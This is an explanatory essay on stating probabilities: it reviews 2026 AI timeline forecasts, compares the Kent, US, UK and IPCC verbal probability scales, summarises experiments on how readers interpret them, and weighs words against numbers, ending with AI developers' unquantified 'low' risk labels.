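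Yudkowsky's objection is strongest as a point about what readers remember. If a forecaster puts the most likely year in a title and that year has a 20% chance, the forecast has an 80% chance of looking wrong to everyone who sees only the title and misses the footnote. But the critics who wanted a later year would have run a similar risk, since "AI 2029" has a 12% chance of naming the right year in the invented forecast. No single year could have shown both that the authors thought AGI might come soon and that they were very unsure when. A title without a year would have avoided the problem, but it would also have hidden the claim that most needed testing.

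### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasts moved earlier again in April. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful for software engineering that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. This milestone comes before AGI, so a newspaper that compared the mid-2028 date with January's AGI date of December 2030 would have made a new version of the earlier mistake by treating forecasts of different events as the same forecast.

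In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. With such AI, a company would do better using only automated researchers than using the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

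Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they reckoned was five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*.

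They then made new forecasts in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. For another forecast, they kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched the new estimate of the speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. This result deserves less weight than the others. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%, so the method keeps the model's rarest futures and relies on the model for what happens next. They also list reasons why the method may have gone wrong. The extrapolations don't depend on the model in the same way, and most of them also point to 2027.

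In April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians implied that it would probably come later. In November 2026, they said that a superhuman researcher would likely arrive in 2027. This is a different kind of claim because it implies a probability above 50%.

The new forecast is also conditional, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose an author gives a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 on that assumption, and a 20% chance to a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027. The unconditional chance is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The author could then say that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down, but that overall it probably won't arrive that year.

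Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that the evidence pointed to earlier dates but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". His advice about planning uses the whole distribution. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

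He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to a superhuman researcher had appeared by the end of 2028. A forecast of 45% for 2027, 30% for 2028 and 25% for later or never would fit those remarks. Someone with this forecast could truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year for the superhuman researcher to arrive and that it will probably not arrive that year.

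## Official scales that give words a numerical range

A forecaster who wants to keep using words can publish a scale that gives a range of probabilities for each approved word. Sherman Kent proposed one for US intelligence after he found that his colleagues had meant anything from 20% to 80% by "a serious possibility". Intelligence agencies and climate scientists now have their own scales, but the same word often has a different range on each.

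### Four scales side by side

Kent and his colleague Max Foster first attached odds to 11 phrases. They saw at once that the steps between the phrases were finer than their evidence could support, so they started again from the odds and settled on five levels. Some colleagues pasted the resulting chart on their office walls, and others laughed at it. Kent published it in an article in 1964.

US intelligence agencies must now follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version. Defence Intelligence also uses the yardstick's terms in its public updates on Russia's war in Ukraine, and explains them in *communicating probability*.

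The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a scale set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Scientists used it for the fifth assessment and again for the sixth, the latest to be completed.

| Part of the scale | Kent, 1964 | US, 2015 | UK, 2025 | IPCC, 2010 |
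|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| High | | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Above even | Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Near even | Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
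| Below even | Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Low | | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Bottom | Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

Kent gave a middle figure and a margin, such as 75% "give or take about 12%", which the table shows as a range. The UK figures are approximate, and the IPCC's boundaries are deliberately "fuzzy".

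"Likely" starts at about 55% on the US and UK scales and at 66% on the IPCC's. Kent accepted "likely" as a synonym for "probable", which started at 63% on his scale. The upper limits differ even more. A US analyst who thinks an event has a 97% chance should call it "almost certain", while an IPCC scientist can correctly call it "likely", because the IPCC's range for "likely" extends to 100%.

A company that will hire staff only if a bill's chance of passing is above 65% can decide to hire if the bill is "likely" to pass in the IPCC's sense, but not if it is "likely" in the US sense, which also covers chances below 65%.

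| Probability | Kent | US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Chances about even | Roughly even chance | No term | About as likely as not |
| 58% | Chances about even | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Probable | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain | Very likely |

The UK yardstick has gaps between its bands, for example from 20% to 25%. The gaps matter little if analysts think in steps of five points, since every multiple of five except 50% has a term. A British analyst who considers an event exactly as likely as not has to choose a term for a higher or lower probability, or use words that aren't on the yardstick.

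The UK bands are also not symmetrical around 50%. A bill with a 60% chance of passing is "likely" to pass, and its failure, at 40%, is a "realistic possibility". If its chance of passing rises to 70%, it is still "likely" to pass, but its failure becomes "unlikely". Kent would have disliked giving "realistic possibility" a range, because he wanted to keep "possible" and "possibility" for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

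To interpret an old assessment, a reader needs the scale in force at the time. Ho and colleagues recorded a Defence Intelligence scale in 2015 on which "realistic possibility" covered 25% to 50%. An assessment from that period could have used the phrase for a 30% chance, which is "unlikely" on the current yardstick.

The IPCC's bands overlap on purpose. "Likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%, so everything that is "very likely" is also "likely". But a reader will reasonably take "likely" to mean 66–90%, assuming that a scientist who believed in a 95% chance would have said "very likely". The overlap is useful when scientists can establish that a probability is at least 66% but not how much higher it is. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors who know more than that to give a range such as 90–95%, or the whole probability distribution, instead of a likelihood term.

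### Likelihood and confidence

All three modern systems distinguish likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence for that probability is.

Suppose two forecasters each give a bill a 70% chance of passing. The first has a full count of votes and knows that the result depends on a few members who will decide on the day. The second has only rumours but will see the count tomorrow. There is a two in three chance that the count will raise the second forecast to 95%, and a one in three chance that it will lower it to 20%. The weighted average is 70%, so both forecasters should regard 70 cents as the fair price today of a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes. But the second should have less confidence in the figure, and a company relying on it should wait a day before hiring anyone.

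The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so "medium confidence" doesn't mean a 50% chance. The UK has three confidence ratings, and its analysts also consider how quickly the situation is changing.

Readers can easily mistake a confidence level for a probability, because everyday English uses the two interchangeably. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* gives the example of someone who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl, meaning that a win is very probable. A sentence such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can then confuse readers, because "high confidence" sounds like a high probability and "unlikely" like a low one. For this reason, ODNI forbids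 analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

That rule doesn't help when the reader gets only a confidence level. IPCC scientists usually attach either a likelihood or a confidence level to a finding, not both. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a change forecast with "medium confidence" needs a probability, and will probably infer one from the confidence level. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, found that the use of confidence terms had kept growing despite critics' complaints that the distinctions between the IPCC's kinds of language were unclear.

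### Whether readers receive the intended range

In experiments that began in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret the IPCC's probability words. They showed people sentences from IPCC reports, such as a prediction that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability that the writers had in mind. Some people saw only the sentence, some could open the IPCC's table of ranges, and some saw the range printed beside the word.

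Readers gave the words probabilities closer to 50% than the official scale does. In one of these experiments, the average best estimate was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", a gap of 10 points, whereas the scale puts the two words at least 33 points apart. Interpretations also varied with readers' own beliefs about climate change, although they were asked what the scientists meant.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the US scale. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw the words alone, a second could click on a link to the scale, a third could see the range by holding the mouse over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets.

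*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) added a group that saw only a numerical range, without a word such as "likely". It used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. The 1,202 participants, from the United States and Canada, saw the scale and then an analyst's forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger. The table shows how many of their best estimates fell inside the official range in each experiment.

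| Experiment | Word alone | Word, with the scale available separately | Word with its range beside it | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, IPCC scale | 21% | 19% | 30% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues, US scale | 59% | 64% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO scale | not shown | 40% | 69% | 69% |

Publishing a scale separately from the text that uses it helped little or not at all, partly because many people don't look it up. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, 47% of those given a link to the scale opened it at least once, and they did so for only about two of the eight sentences. Printing the range beside the word worked better in every experiment, and Budescu and colleagues found the same in a study covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

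Wintle and colleagues also measured how much readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points (5 to 15) out of the 19 that they cover together (1 to 20), an overlap of about 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. This measure gives a lower score to readers whose range is narrower than the official one, even if it lies wholly inside it. Someone who takes a 40–60% phrase to mean 45–55% scores only 50%.

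The US scale did much better than the IPCC's even when people saw only the words. Its ranges are easier for readers to match. The people Wintle and colleagues surveyed put "likely" at about 75% on average when they saw the word on its own, which is inside the US range and towards the lower end of the IPCC's. The IPCC's "very likely" also covers only 90% to 100%, so a reader who takes it to mean 85% counts as wrong under the IPCC scale but right under the US one.

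In Mandel and Irwin's study, the group that saw only the words did surprisingly badly, even though everyone in the comparison had seen the ranges a moment earlier. Their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. About 37% of them answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw a word with its range and 6% of those who saw the range alone. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people use 50% to mean "I don't know", and that about a tenth of people can't translate these words into numbers.

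The wording of Mandel and Irwin's forecast may partly explain the answers of about 50%. Participants read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that *half* of the civilians would survive, or would die. Because "half" was the only number they saw, people who had to give a percentage might well have answered 50%. Wintle and colleagues' sentences contained no such hint, which could explain some of the difference between the two experiments. The advantage of numbers remained when Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%, so it doesn't depend on this group alone.

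Even when the text included the range "60%–90%" or "10%–40%", nearly a third of readers gave a best estimate outside it.

Ho and colleagues changed the scale to suit its readers. They asked Americans what four IPCC words meant and set the boundaries where people were equally inclined to use either of two neighbouring words. One version put "likely" at 40–75% and "very likely" at 75–100%. Between 41% and 50% of British and Australian readers' best estimates of what the words meant fell inside the new ranges, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's. A small part of this gain comes from the new ranges being somewhat wider on average. However, "likely" now includes events with a less than even chance of happening. That is a strange definition to give a scientist, even if it describes how the public reads the word in a list that has no term for an even chance.

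### The case for words

The UK government says that analysts use words instead of figures such as 55% so that readers don't overestimate how precise the judgements are. Most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. Words also feel more natural to many people, and most forecasters prefer them. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of the probability forecasts were in words, although the service calculates percentages.

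Kent called the colleagues who resisted his chart "poets", and himself and his allies "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The poets' best argument was that many readers are poets too, and won't notice that a mathematician carefully chose "probable" over "almost certain". Kent deplored this but admitted it. Experiments support the argument, since readers given a scale separately from the text still relied mostly on their own sense of the words.

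Using words instead of numbers also protects forecasters, because nobody can score "a serious possibility" afterwards. Ho and colleagues note that numbers make forecasters more accountable and can expose errors of judgement, which gives some professionals a reason to avoid them. Without numbers, it is harder for other people to tell how good an analyst is. An official scale removes part of the protection, because a hundred "likely" forecasts on the US scale should come true between 55 and 80 times, apart from luck.

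Some analysts think the official scales are too precise. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments reports that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. The article proposes four bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. ICD 203 doesn't require that precision, since its "likely" band is 25 points wide and the multiples of five are only boundaries between bands. The article's complaint about debates over "likely" versus "very likely" is fairer, though four bands would still leave boundaries to argue about.

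### The case for numbers

The objection about false precision applies to a single figure such as 73%, not to a range. An analyst who writes "55–80%" is exactly as vague as one who writes "likely" under ICD 203, but the reader doesn't need to know the scale. Mandel and Irwin found that adding the word to the range brought no benefit. They didn't test single figures, so their results don't show whether readers would treat one as more exact than the forecaster intended.

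Wintle and colleagues describe a trial from 2004 to 2011 in which a Canadian intelligence unit added figures out of ten to its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, partly because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but later got used to them. According to the person who ran the trial, they also paid more attention to their judgements.

Forecasting records can show whether finer numbers contain information or merely look precise. If a forecaster with a credence of 80% has to say "likely" on the US scale, a reader's natural guess is the middle of the band, 67.5%. Replacing 80% with 67.5% adds (0.80 − 0.675)², or about 0.016, to the expected Brier score. If a forecaster's credences are spread evenly across a band of width w, the average increase is w²/12, which is about 0.005 for the US "likely" band, where w is 0.25.

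This calculation assumes that the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated. If events the forecaster puts at 60% happen as often as those they put at 75%, rounding away the difference does no harm. Critics of precision believe this is the case in world politics.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into small sets of categories, including the seven that ICD 203 recommends. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss of accuracy didn't depend on extreme probabilities, on questions that would be settled soon or on the choice of scoring rule.

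So the finer distinctions were informative, at least for people who answered precisely worded questions and received scores. Intelligence analysts often face vaguer questions and learn the outcome late or never, so their finer distinctions may be less informative. But an organisation can check this only if it records numbers, even if it publishes words.

Rounding a forecast matters most in practice near zero, though it barely changes the Brier score there. "Almost no chance" on the US scale covers 1% to 5%. Rounding a correct forecast of 1% to 3%, the middle of the band, adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. But someone buying protection against a disaster should be willing to pay three times as much at 3% as at 1%.

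### Risk labels that come without a scale

AI developers' 2026 risk reports call some risks "low" or "very low". None of the four scales uses these terms for likelihood, so the terms have no official numerical range. The IPCC uses both to rate confidence in a finding, and "very low" confidence means the finding has weak support.

"Risk" also combines two quantities. Mastrandrea and colleagues define it as a function of probability and consequence. A "very low" risk could therefore mean that a disaster is very unlikely, that it would do little harm, or some mixture of the two. A one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion and a 50% chance of losing $2 million both amount to an average loss of $1 million, but people would prepare for them very differently.

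When a report gives no range, a reader can still draw some conclusions from the label. If the report uses its words consistently, a "very low" risk is smaller than a "low" one. A developer that releases a model after calling its risk "low" presumably judged the risk to be below the level that would have stopped the release. A reader who doesn't know that level can't turn the label into a probability or compare it with another developer's "low".

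A ranked list of words is a weak substitute for numbers. Mandel and Irwin showed some people the NATO scale without its percentages, and others the full scale before they read a probability word. The two groups' best estimates were similarly poor, and the ranges given by people who saw no percentages matched the official ones slightly less well.

Leaving out the numerical range matters more for "very low" than for "likely". Most people would place "likely" somewhere between 50% and 95%, so the highest reading is about twice the lowest. "Very low" could describe a 1% chance or a one-in-a-million chance, which is 10,000 times smaller. If a precaution against a catastrophe is worth taking whenever the chance is above 0.1%, it is worth taking at 1% but not at one in a million.

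Some governments attach numbers even to risks that are hard to estimate. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials working on the UK's national risk register define a "reasonable worst-case scenario", express its likelihood as a percentage, and then convert that to a score from 1 to 5. For terrorist and cyber attacks, they use the probability yardstick along with judgements of the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

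A developer who calls the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe "very low" may be unable to justify an exact percentage, but has already ruled out 30% and could say what else they rule out. An upper limit requires less evidence than a single figure and may be enough to make a decision. If the threshold is 0.1%, "below 1%" doesn't show whether the probability is under the threshold, but "below 0.01%" does, provided the reader believes the limit.
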